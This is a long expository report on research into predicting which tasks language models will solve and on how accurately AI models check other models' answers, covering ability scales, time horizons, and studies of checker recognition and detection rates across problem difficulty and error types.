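Among the 15 models in the study, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, quantities and picking out relevant information, and some of these gains appeared in models with only 7 billion parameters. The need for specialist knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to pay for a large model than the need for logic. But the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the published abilities are of little use for judging current models.

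#### How well the ratings predict success

A simple classifier, trained on the 19 numbers and a model's past results, predicts whether the model will solve a new question. Its score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model solved than to one the model failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares ADeLe's scores with those of simpler predictors, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

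| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, using average word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Volume, Atypicality and Unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

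All of these predictors learned from questions with known answers, but none needs the answer to the new question. Performance on new benchmarks drops most for the predictors trained on question text, probably because they learn quirks of the old benchmarks. ADeLe's performance drops less, but its advantage over asking GPT-4o for a rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. A user with an unusual request therefore gets much of the benefit by asking a model once for a rating.

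ADeLe's predictions also got worse for models that reason at length. On new benchmarks, its prediction score for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while its score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since a predictor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails.

Even a correct rating doesn't always predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. The human raters and GPT-4o both assigned level 5 to a question about which manipulation technique suits a cancer patient with back pain, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. The question was multiple-choice, so luck is one possible explanation.

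### Putting people and jobs on the same scales

The levels are easier to interpret if they correspond to what people can do. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, recalibrate ADeLe's scales so that a task's level depends on the share p of the world's population that could do it:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base B of 10, a task that 1% of people can do is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can do is at level 3. With a base of 4, the 1% task would be at about level 3.3. The researchers estimate the base separately for each scale, because the share of people who can do a level 3 task may differ between reasoning and knowledge. This also raises a doubt about how ADeLe measures ability, since keeping a question only if no other demand has a higher level makes most sense if the levels mean the same thing on every scale.

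Nobody has tested the whole world, so the recalibration depends on extrapolation. Romero and colleagues take questions from school assessments and cognitive tests with published results. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask it to predict the rate for the world's population. They tested the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for their best prompts. But extrapolating from a full sample to the world is a larger step, and there is no result to compare the prediction with. On the recalibrated scales, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

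*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to jobs. It also uses 18 capabilities with levels from 0 to 5, but a different set, covering memory, control of attention and planning, objects and space, and communication. The researchers measured six AI systems on these capabilities and surveyed 410 employees in six occupational fields.

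Prunty and colleagues would ideally have rated each workplace task with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions. They consider this rarely feasible, because employees can't rate every task they do and few jobs have a ready-made collection of tasks for a model to rate. Instead, they asked employees how important each capability was to their work. An accountant might say that working memory is very important without saying whether the job needs level 2 or level 5. The resulting score can show which system's strengths best match a job, but not whether the system is good enough to do it. They therefore recommend using the score to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

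### Timing a skilled person

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimate how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, many of them in software, run models on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success rate against human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

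METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

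ADeLe's Volume scale is also based on human time, but an annotator estimates the time from the rubric. Level 3 is 10 to 100 minutes, level 4 is 100 to 1,000 minutes, and level 5+ is anything longer. Since 1,000 minutes is 16 hours and 40 minutes, both measures reach their limits at about the same task length. Volume gives a three-day project and a three-month project the same level, and METR doesn't yet have the tasks to compare models reliably on either.

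Time is the easiest of these measures for a user to apply. Most people can guess how long a job in their own field would take, even without an answer key or a rubric. The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension explains and predicts too little. Its results support this, since Volume, its time-based dimension, ranked eighth of 19 in importance for predicting success. Time may matter more on METR's tasks, which range from seconds to many hours of work.

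### Two tasks that take half an hour

Suppose a librarian has to sort 50 untidy catalogue entries by author and then by year, while an engineer wants to work out from a one-paragraph description of a login protocol whether and how an eavesdropper could use it to impersonate a user. A competent person needs 30 minutes for either task, so METR's measure rates them the same. ADeLe's Volume scale also rates them the same, placing both at level 3.

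The two tasks differ on ADeLe's knowledge scales. Sorting by name and date takes elementary-school knowledge, so it is about level 1 in the formal sciences, while the rubric lists advanced cryptography as an example of level 5+. Sorting may well score higher on the attention scale, since the librarian has to keep track of 50 entries. ADeLe therefore doesn't rank the tasks by overall depth, but it does show that they need different abilities.

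The pass rates depend on which models attempt the tasks. Suppose large models put each entry in the right place 98% of the time, with independent errors. They would get all 50 right in 0.98^50, or 36%, of attempts. Small models trained to work carefully might place 99.9% of entries correctly, and so get all 50 right in 95% of attempts. If the large models solve the login problem 60% of the time and the small ones 5% of the time, the two sets of pass rates put the tasks in opposite orders of difficulty. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call it amalgamation when a task is hard only because it combines many easy steps.

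| Measure | Sorting 50 entries | Login protocol | Which looks deeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, large models | 36% | 60% | Sorting |
| Pass rate, small careful models | 95% | 5% | Login protocol |
| ADeLe, formal-science knowledge | Level 1 | Level 5+ | Login protocol |
| ADeLe, Volume | Level 3 | Level 3 | Neither |
| Skilled human time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Neither |

The knowledge rating is the most useful row for choosing a model. The librarian can split the list into batches or have a model write a short sorting program, but splitting the engineer's paragraph won't supply missing knowledge of cryptography.

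### Measuring the depth of a check

The five rows don't show how hard the answers are to check. A checker can test the sorted list by comparing each entry with the next, which takes 49 comparisons, and confirming that all 50 original entries are still there. That takes less work than sorting and no extra knowledge.

How hard it is to check an answer about the login protocol depends on what the answer is. If the answer describes an attack, the checker can follow it message by message. If the answer is that no attack exists, the checker has no similarly short test, just as it has none for a claim that a program has no bugs. The question's pass rate, ratings and human time are the same in both cases, so a measure of checking difficulty has to take into account the answer as well as the task.

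None of ADeLe's 18 scales rates how hard an answer is to check, and METR's time horizons measure only how well models complete tasks. But researchers can use the ADeLe rubrics to rate checking as a task in its own right. The examples for level 5+ on the Volume scale include marking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises and auditing a year of financial transactions. Researchers could extend this by putting a question and a proposed answer into a single item, asking whether the answer is correct, and rating the demands of that item.

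The annotator might miss the error too. GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem looks like routine arithmetic, and an annotator who doesn't notice the missing pair (2, 2) would rate it as easy to check. The rating would be too low for the plausible errors that a user most needs to know about.

ADeLe's definition of ability also doesn't suit a yes-or-no verdict, because guessing gives 50% success. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers, a checker that approves everything would have a flat curve at 50%, so no single level would represent its ability. Researchers would need separate curves for the recognition rate and the detection rate. Until such a scale exists, they can group problems by pass rate and measure both rates in each group.

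## How much better does a stronger checker do?

Zhou and colleagues, whose study supplied the primes problem, grouped problems by pass rate and measured recognition and detection rates in each group. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model served as both producer and checker. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning about written statements or graduate-level science.

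Each model attempted every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty is its pass rate averaged across the producers, and a checker's ability is its pass rate when it solves the problems itself. This let the researchers separate the effects of problem difficulty, producer strength and checker ability. Zhou and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates no longer apply to the best models. Later studies have tested several of the same patterns on newer models.

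### Checkers often solve the problem again

Checkers accept more of the correct answers when the problem is easier. Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, and this recognition rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three subjects. The detection rate showed no clear trend, which is surprising because one might expect errors to be harder to spot in hard problems.

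The reason seems to be that a checker often works out its own answer and compares the two. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls are the same colour, and moving either one restores the match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the checker, counted only one of those two balls, answered 1/5 (its own reasoning would give 1/6), and rejected the correct solution.

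To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's verdicts on them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Faulty re-solving is therefore a large cause of wrongful rejections, though most contain no such mistake. The figure covers only one checker, and a mistake in its written reasoning may not have decided the verdict.

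Some wrongful rejections are also debatable. One question states that platypuses are mammals without teeth and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key has "uncertain", because nothing in the question rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "no", as many people would.

On multiple-choice questions, a checker that re-solves the problem and gets it wrong can do worse than chance. Suppose there are three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its recognition rate is 0. A wrong answer from the producer matches the checker's choice half the time, so its detection rate is 0.5. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25, half the score of random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest language-reasoning questions, some of which have three options. The effect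 is much weaker with ten options, as in the knowledge questions, where the same checker would detect 8/9 of wrong answers and score 0.44.

However, checkers can't just be re-solving the problem. A checker that always solved the problem independently and compared final answers would reject nearly every wrong answer in mathematics, because two models seldom arrive at the same wrong number by chance. Its recognition rate would roughly equal its pass rate. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the mathematics problems of medium difficulty, so this method would give it a recognition rate of 0.8, a detection rate near 1 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.9, but its actual balanced accuracy was about 0.75.

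### Strong producers make errors that checkers miss

The share of wrong answers a checker catches depends heavily on which model produced them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every producer got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per producer for each problem, so the drop doesn't come from the stronger producer failing only on harder problems. The rate at which checkers accepted correct answers changed much less. It was mostly above 70% and came close to 100% for the strongest producers.

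The effect on precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, is large. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 90% of the correct answers from either producer. Because it accepts 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.08 for Qwen3-32B. If half of each producer's answers are correct, precision is 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and 52% for Qwen3-32B. Even if the checker accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, precision would be only 55%.

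A strong producer is right more often before the check, so its approved answers may still be better. If Qwen3-32B is right 90% of the time, 90.7% of its approved answers are right. Llama-3.1-8B would have to be right 78% of the time before the check to reach the same precision, a gain of about 13 percentage points. The stronger producer is still the better choice for a user who can afford it, unless the weaker one is nearly as accurate.

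On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Across whole subjects, checking typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model writing the answers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the kind of error strong producers make. Among 98,782 wrong answers, the share with a contradiction, a basic slip or no final answer fell as the producer's ability rose, which leaves the checker fewer obvious faults to find. They also told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the answer, but its detection rate still fell as producers got stronger. The checker could see the producer's solution while writing its own, so it may have followed that solution. It may also make the same mistakes without seeing the solution.

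Errors in the answer key might explain part of the drop. When the key is wrong, a strong producer is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer and be marked wrong. A checker that accepts this answer then appears to have missed an error. The researchers guarded against mistakes in matching answers to the key, but that doesn't correct the key itself.

Other work is consistent with the main result. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge whether its answer is correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger size and further training made the answers much more accurate but did not make the errors easier to detect. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of checkers for academic citations, two models caught 72% to 73% of the fake citations written by a language model and 87% to 94% of those made by altering real entries. Detection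 rates measured on artificially altered answers may therefore overstate how well checkers perform in real use.

### Where a stronger checker helps

Averaged over all problems, checking accuracy rises almost linearly with the share of problems a model solves. The relationship changes when the problems are separated by difficulty. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Problems | Average pass rate | Effect of the checker's own solving ability |
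|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Balanced accuracy rises at first, then levels off near 0.65 |
| Medium | 40–50% | Balanced accuracy rises almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Balanced accuracy rises in a line, then sharply among checkers that solve about 90% or more |

On hard questions in the other two subjects, a checker's solving ability made almost no difference to its accuracy.

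The medium results closely follow a line, with a correlation above 0.9, but the line is shallow. An extra 30 points of solving ability came with only about 5 points of balanced accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, while a model that solved about 50% had roughly 0.70.

On the easiest problems, solving ability is no longer a useful guide to how well a model checks solutions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the mathematics problems whose average pass rate was above 90%, yet their balanced accuracy as checkers differed by about 0.1. A model may know how to solve a problem and still miss a subtle error in another model's solution. A user choosing a checker for such problems has to test how well each candidate checks.

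Zhou and colleagues then compared the verification gain from a strong checker, GPT-4o, with that from a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was narrow at both ends of the difficulty range, where neither checker's gain exceeded about 0.1. On easy problems, the small checker does about as well as the large one, because both recognised most correct answers and there were few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, neither is much use. The stronger checker is worth paying for on problems of medium difficulty. When the producer was strong, however, neither checker's gain exceeded about 0.1 at any difficulty.

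In the easy zone, a small difference in verification gain can still mean a large difference in the errors that remain. Suppose 95% of answers are correct and two checkers each accept 95% of those, but one rejects 80% of the wrong answers and the other only 40%. Their precision is 98.9% and 96.8%, a difference of about two points. But 3.2% of the answers the second checker approves are wrong, almost three times the first checker's 1.1%. That may not matter for checking homework, but the stronger checker is still worth paying for when checking drug doses.

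Zhou and colleagues also measured difficulty without an answer key, grouping the problems by how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B to each one differed. They found similar patterns in recognition rates and in the effect of the checker's ability.

A user can find where the zones begin and end by running both checkers on a sample of problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, using half of the problems to compare the checkers and the other half to see whether the results held. In both halves, GPT-4o had only a small lead on the hardest problems but a clear lead on those that were hard but not the hardest. A stronger checker can therefore help most on problems that are only slightly easier than those where it barely helps.

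### Checking Olympiad proofs step by step

Most of the problems in that study have a short final answer that a checker can compare with its own. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on longer solutions, mostly to problems with no such answer. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected 200 solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of mid-2025. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked 1,080 correct and 780 wrong, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error.

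Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. The table shows nine of those models. The last two columns can be calculated from the two rates and the number of correct and wrong steps.

| Checker | Recognition rate | Detection rate | Share of all steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 60% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 71% | 77% |
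| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 72% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 80% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 93% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 92% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 95% | 60% |

A program that accepted every step would have a precision of 58%, and the last three checkers did almost no better. Pandit and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as overwhelmingly labelling steps as correct. It did accept nearly every correct step, but it also caught 44% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B came much closer to accepting every step.

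These checkers differ almost entirely in how many wrong steps they catch. GPT-5 caught nearly eight times as many as Llama-3.3-70B and accepted slightly fewer of the correct steps. A model's size is a poor guide to how many wrong steps it will catch. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, caught more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large but doesn't reason at length before answering.

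The amount of reasoning also matters within one model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can run, have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Pandit and colleagues scored them by the harmonic mean of the recognition and detection rates, which is low if either rate is low. gpt-oss-120B scored 61 on the low setting and 75 on high. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 71 on high, which is better than the larger model did on low. A comparison between a small and a large checker therefore means little unless we know how long each was allowed to reason.

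Checkers do better when they only have to judge whole proofs, because finding one fault is enough to reject a proof. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed proofs and gpt-oss-20B rejected 77%, including rejections for the wrong reason. GPT-5 correctly identified the first wrong step in 63% of the flawed proofs, and gpt-oss-20B did so in 40%. A verdict is enough to discard a bad proof, but repairing it requires knowing where the error is.

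#### Checking rates and solving rates

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve problems and how well they check their own solutions. For each solution, they calculated the share of steps the model got right and the share it judged correctly. The second share was higher on nearly all problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model whose work it checks.

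The comparison is easy to pass because the checking rate is simply the share of steps judged correctly. A program that accepts every step would match the producer's solving rate, and a model beats that rate if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The result therefore shows that these models can check to some extent, but not that checking a proof is easier than writing one.

The table is better evidence for the hopeful view. gpt-oss-20B probably couldn't write better Olympiad proofs than GPT-5, yet it caught 57% of the errors in solutions by GPT-5 and two other leading models. That may be enough for a first pass, but a quarter of the steps it accepted were wrong, so it isn't enough for someone relying on a proof without further checks.

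### Do the two studies conflict?

On hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 however capable the checker was. On the much harder problems in Hard2Verify, general-purpose language models judged steps with a balanced accuracy ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.87 for GPT-5. Taken at face value, these results conflict on whether a stronger checker helps with hard problems.

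The most likely explanation is that the "hard" problems in the first study were hard for the 15 models it tested. Even the best of these models solved no more than about 60% of the hard mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checking becomes reliable only once a model can solve most problems of that kind. GPT-5 is much stronger than any model they tested and may be past that point on many Olympiad problems. If so, the plateau applies only to that generation of models, and as models improve, problems move from the zone where no checker helps to the one where a strong checker does. Users should therefore check again which problems fall in each zone with each new generation of checkers.

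Checkers also failed differently in the two studies. In the first, harder problems mainly lowered the recognition rate, because checkers compared correct answers with their own wrong ones. In the second, even weak checkers accepted most correct steps, but they also accepted wrong ones. One reason is that all the solutions in Hard2Verify came from strong producers, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that checkers accept most answers from strong producers, right or wrong. The form of the task probably matters too. A checker that can't solve an arithmetic problem may still get a wrong number and reject the producer's answer because it differs. A step in a proof often has no number to compare, so a checker that can't follow the argument has no obvious reason to reject it.

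The two studies agree on the effect of the producer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest producer of the three. Human experts graded these steps, so a faulty answer key probably doesn't explain the pattern.

### Results with newer models

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with two reasoning models, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Like the other checkers, these models accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors by stronger producers. They also caught more errors on easier problems, which the other checkers did not. Long reasoning seems to help a checker find errors when the problem is easy enough for it. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without long reasoning, showed the first two trends in mathematics.

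In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on whole Olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and the two gpt-oss models. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. This range is much narrower than in Hard2Verify, partly because every model here was trained to reason and judging a whole proof is easier than judging each step.

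Here too, the smaller models did worse mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their detection rate was 13.3 percentage points lower on average, while recognition rates differed by only about one point. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a "false negative", where most papers would call it a false positive.) Suppose half of all proofs are correct and both checkers accept 85% of those. If the stronger checker catches 90% of flawed proofs and the weaker one catches 77%, then about 11% of the proofs the stronger checker approves are flawed, compared with 21% for the weaker one.

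The smaller models were also less consistent. The researchers asked each model for three verdicts on every proof, and the share of proofs on which all three matched was up to 25 percentage points lower for the smaller models. A single verdict from a smaller model may therefore change on a second try.

The prompt affected accuracy more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. The gap between the best and worst models was only 11 points. The smaller models made up much of their deficit with a set of more specialised prompts, so part of it seems to come from how they approach the check rather than what they can follow.

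#### The same checker on two exams

A checker can be useful on one set of questions and harmful on a harder one. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had a producer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defend its answers to a smaller checker, Claude Haiku 4.5. The producer split its argument into three to five claims, and the checker accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim. They treated an answer as reliable only if the checker accepted it and the producer had never changed it.

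On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 77% of the answers passed this test, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level academic questions, the answers from the same two models that Haiku approved were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than those it did not approve, so r and d added up to less than 1.

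With GPT-5.5 as producer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as checker, accepted answers on Humanity's Last Exam were 27.9 points more accurate than the rest. Checking can therefore work on this exam, but because both models changed, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checker. In a GPQA comparison that kept the producer fixed, a stronger checker widened the accuracy gap between accepted and other answers from 6.6 to 17.3 points.

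#### When size adds little

In some recent tests, a larger checker was hardly better. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests how well models judge whether an agent that operates software through its screen has completed its task. Models ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of checking reached 74%.

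*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also found that training mattered more than size. Increasing a trained checker from 7 to 32 billion parameters improved accuracy by about 4 points, but the individual comparisons between large and small checkers were not statistically significant. Training on geometry problems added 10 to 11 points at either size. Both results fit the earlier finding that general ability helps only in certain conditions, though here the limit seems to be the checker's method rather than the task's difficulty.

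The gap can also be small because both checkers are good. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested a checking system called Sauron, which gathers evidence before it gives a verdict, on several current models. Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, and 0.91 with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. It made 131 wrong verdicts with Luna and 65 with Sol, but cost $7.80 with Luna and $298 with Sol. Keeping Sol but replacing Sauron with a rival system added almost as many errors as switching to Luna, for a total of 121 wrong verdicts, and cost $388.

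## Which errors does a weak checker let through?

A detection rate averages over different kinds of error. A checker that rejects 60% of wrong answers may catch nearly every contradiction but almost none of the cases the producer left out. Sorting errors by what a checker needs to detect them helps predict which ones will reach the user.

Suppose a school gives a model a coach company's prices and terms and asks it for the cheapest way to take 94 pupils and 8 adults to a museum. The model's plan could go wrong in at least five ways.

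| Kind of error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction inside the text | The coaches leave at 8:30 in one paragraph and at 9:15 in another | The text |
| Claim at odds with a supplied source | The plan says the school can cancel free of charge until 7 days before the trip, but the terms say 14 | The text and the source |
| Missing premise or case | The budget includes tickets for the pupils but not for the adults | An idea of what a complete plan contains |
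| False domain knowledge | The plan says a driver may legally drive for seven hours without a break, but the limit in the EU is four and a half | The fact, or somewhere to look it up |
| Misread task | The plan has the lowest price per seat, but so many seats are empty that another plan costs less in total | Its own reading of the request |

The kind of error depends partly on what the checker is given. If the school also supplies the rules on driving hours, the false claim about the driver contradicts a source, which makes it easier to catch. Some errors also belong to two kinds. For example, GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem omits a case and states a false rule.

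### Omissions are harder to see than contradictions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models noticed errors of the first three kinds. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short description. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote a step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour in each was morally acceptable, and the researchers confirmed that these arguments were sound. They left some unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one. To create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. To create an omission, they deleted a step that the conclusion depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap.

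In one test, a model checked each argument five times, with 50 arguments for each type of error. It flagged contradictions in 100% of calls and hallucinations in 95.6%, but omissions in only 28.4%. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were also tested with a single call per argument. They caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of hallucinations and 30% to 68% of omissions.

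Asking the same model again doesn't help much. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of catching each omission, five calls would catch 81% of the omissions at least once. The five calls actually caught 42%, so the model missed mostly the same omissions each time.

Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for a checker to catch than contradictions or invented details, because the error is not visible in the text. To notice a missing step, the checker has to work out what a complete argument would contain, which is much closer to doing the task itself. People have more trouble with omissions too. When 800 participants each read one argument, 69% of those shown a contradiction reported an error, compared with 66% for an invented detail, 39% for an omission and 15.5% for a sound argument. Participants were also less likely to report an error when the argument used phrases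 such as "without doubt".

The conclusion also influenced the readers. When a sound argument ended in the verdict the benchmark counts as correct, 4% of readers reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 27% when it ended in the opposite verdict. This resembles the behavior of a model that solves the problem again and compares answers. Such a checker is unlikely to flag an omission that leaves the conclusion unchanged.

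The wording of the request made a large difference to the models. The researchers compared three prompts.

| Prompt | Sound arguments accepted | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 80% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 80% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also tells the model to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

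If half of all arguments are sound and the rest contain an omission, the checker's approval is right 54% of the time with the first prompt, 79% with the second and 83% with the third. The third prompt gains four points over the second, but it makes the checker reject half of all sound arguments and catch fewer of the other two kinds of error.

The definitions, by contrast, more than doubled the share of omissions the checker caught, without adding false alarms. Much of the checker's weakness seems to come from not being told what to look for. But the definitions described exactly the errors the researchers had planted, and someone checking real work may not know which kind to expect.

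Moral arguments are also an awkward test of omissions, because a writer may leave out a step that seems too obvious to state. An omission is clearer when a budget leaves out eight tickets. Still, omissions were also the most common error in the arguments that the six models wrote themselves, where no errors were planted.

### Faulty reasoning and false knowledge

A checker can test a derivation, even without the answer, by checking whether each step follows from the one before. This doesn't work for a bare statement of fact. In a setup studied by Sedoc and colleagues, a producer defends its answer against a checker's challenges. They use the distinction between derivations and bare facts to explain why the same checker seemed much more useful in chemistry than in physics.

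The researchers measure usefulness as the accuracy of the answers that the checker accepted and the producer never changed, minus the accuracy of the rest. With GPT-5.4 as producer and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as checker, this gap on GPQA Diamond was 46.2 percentage points in chemistry and 9.9 in physics. Their explanation is that a wrong sign or ratio visibly breaks a chemical derivation, while a checker can spot a mistaken physical intuition only if it has enough knowledge to ask the right question.

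The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate the number of answers behind each gap. In the table, "withheld" means that the checker did not accept the answer or that the producer changed it.

| Checker and questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA chemistry | 15 of 57 | 36 of 36 | +46.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA physics | 59 of 82 | 3 of 4 | +9.9 |
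| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 46 of 54 | 21 of 35 | +49.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine | 34 of 60 | 53 of 87 | +17.1 |

These counts don't support the explanation for chemistry and physics. GPT-5.4 got four physics questions wrong, and the checker withheld three of those answers. The gap is small because nearly all the answers it withheld were correct too. In chemistry, the producer was wrong far more often, and the checker withheld every wrong answer along with almost three quarters of the correct ones. The checker's balanced accuracy was 0.63 in chemistry and 0.73 in physics, but four wrong answers are too few to give the physics figure much weight.

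Results on Humanity's Last Exam provide somewhat better evidence for the distinction. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers and withheld about 60% of the wrong ones in both mathematics and biology. But it accepted 85% of the correct answers in mathematics and only 57% in biology and medicine. One likely reason is that a checker can confirm a mathematical argument by working through it, but has no similar way to confirm a medical fact it hasn't learned. If so, the missing knowledge caused the checker to withhold more correct answers rather than let more errors through.

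Claude Haiku 4.5 had a worse problem on the same exam. It accepted 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. Only 15.2% of those were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest, which is the −7.1 point gap mentioned earlier. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a checker has to know something about a claim to challenge it. Haiku challenged answers on subjects it partly knew, where the questions tended to be easier, and accepted answers it couldn't assess.

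That explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't test it by sorting Haiku's challenges by subject knowledge. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. If this pair answered the same 513 questions as GPT-5.5 and Gemini, a checker whose verdicts were unrelated to correctness would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Haiku's approval was either misleading or uninformative, so a user should not have relied on it.

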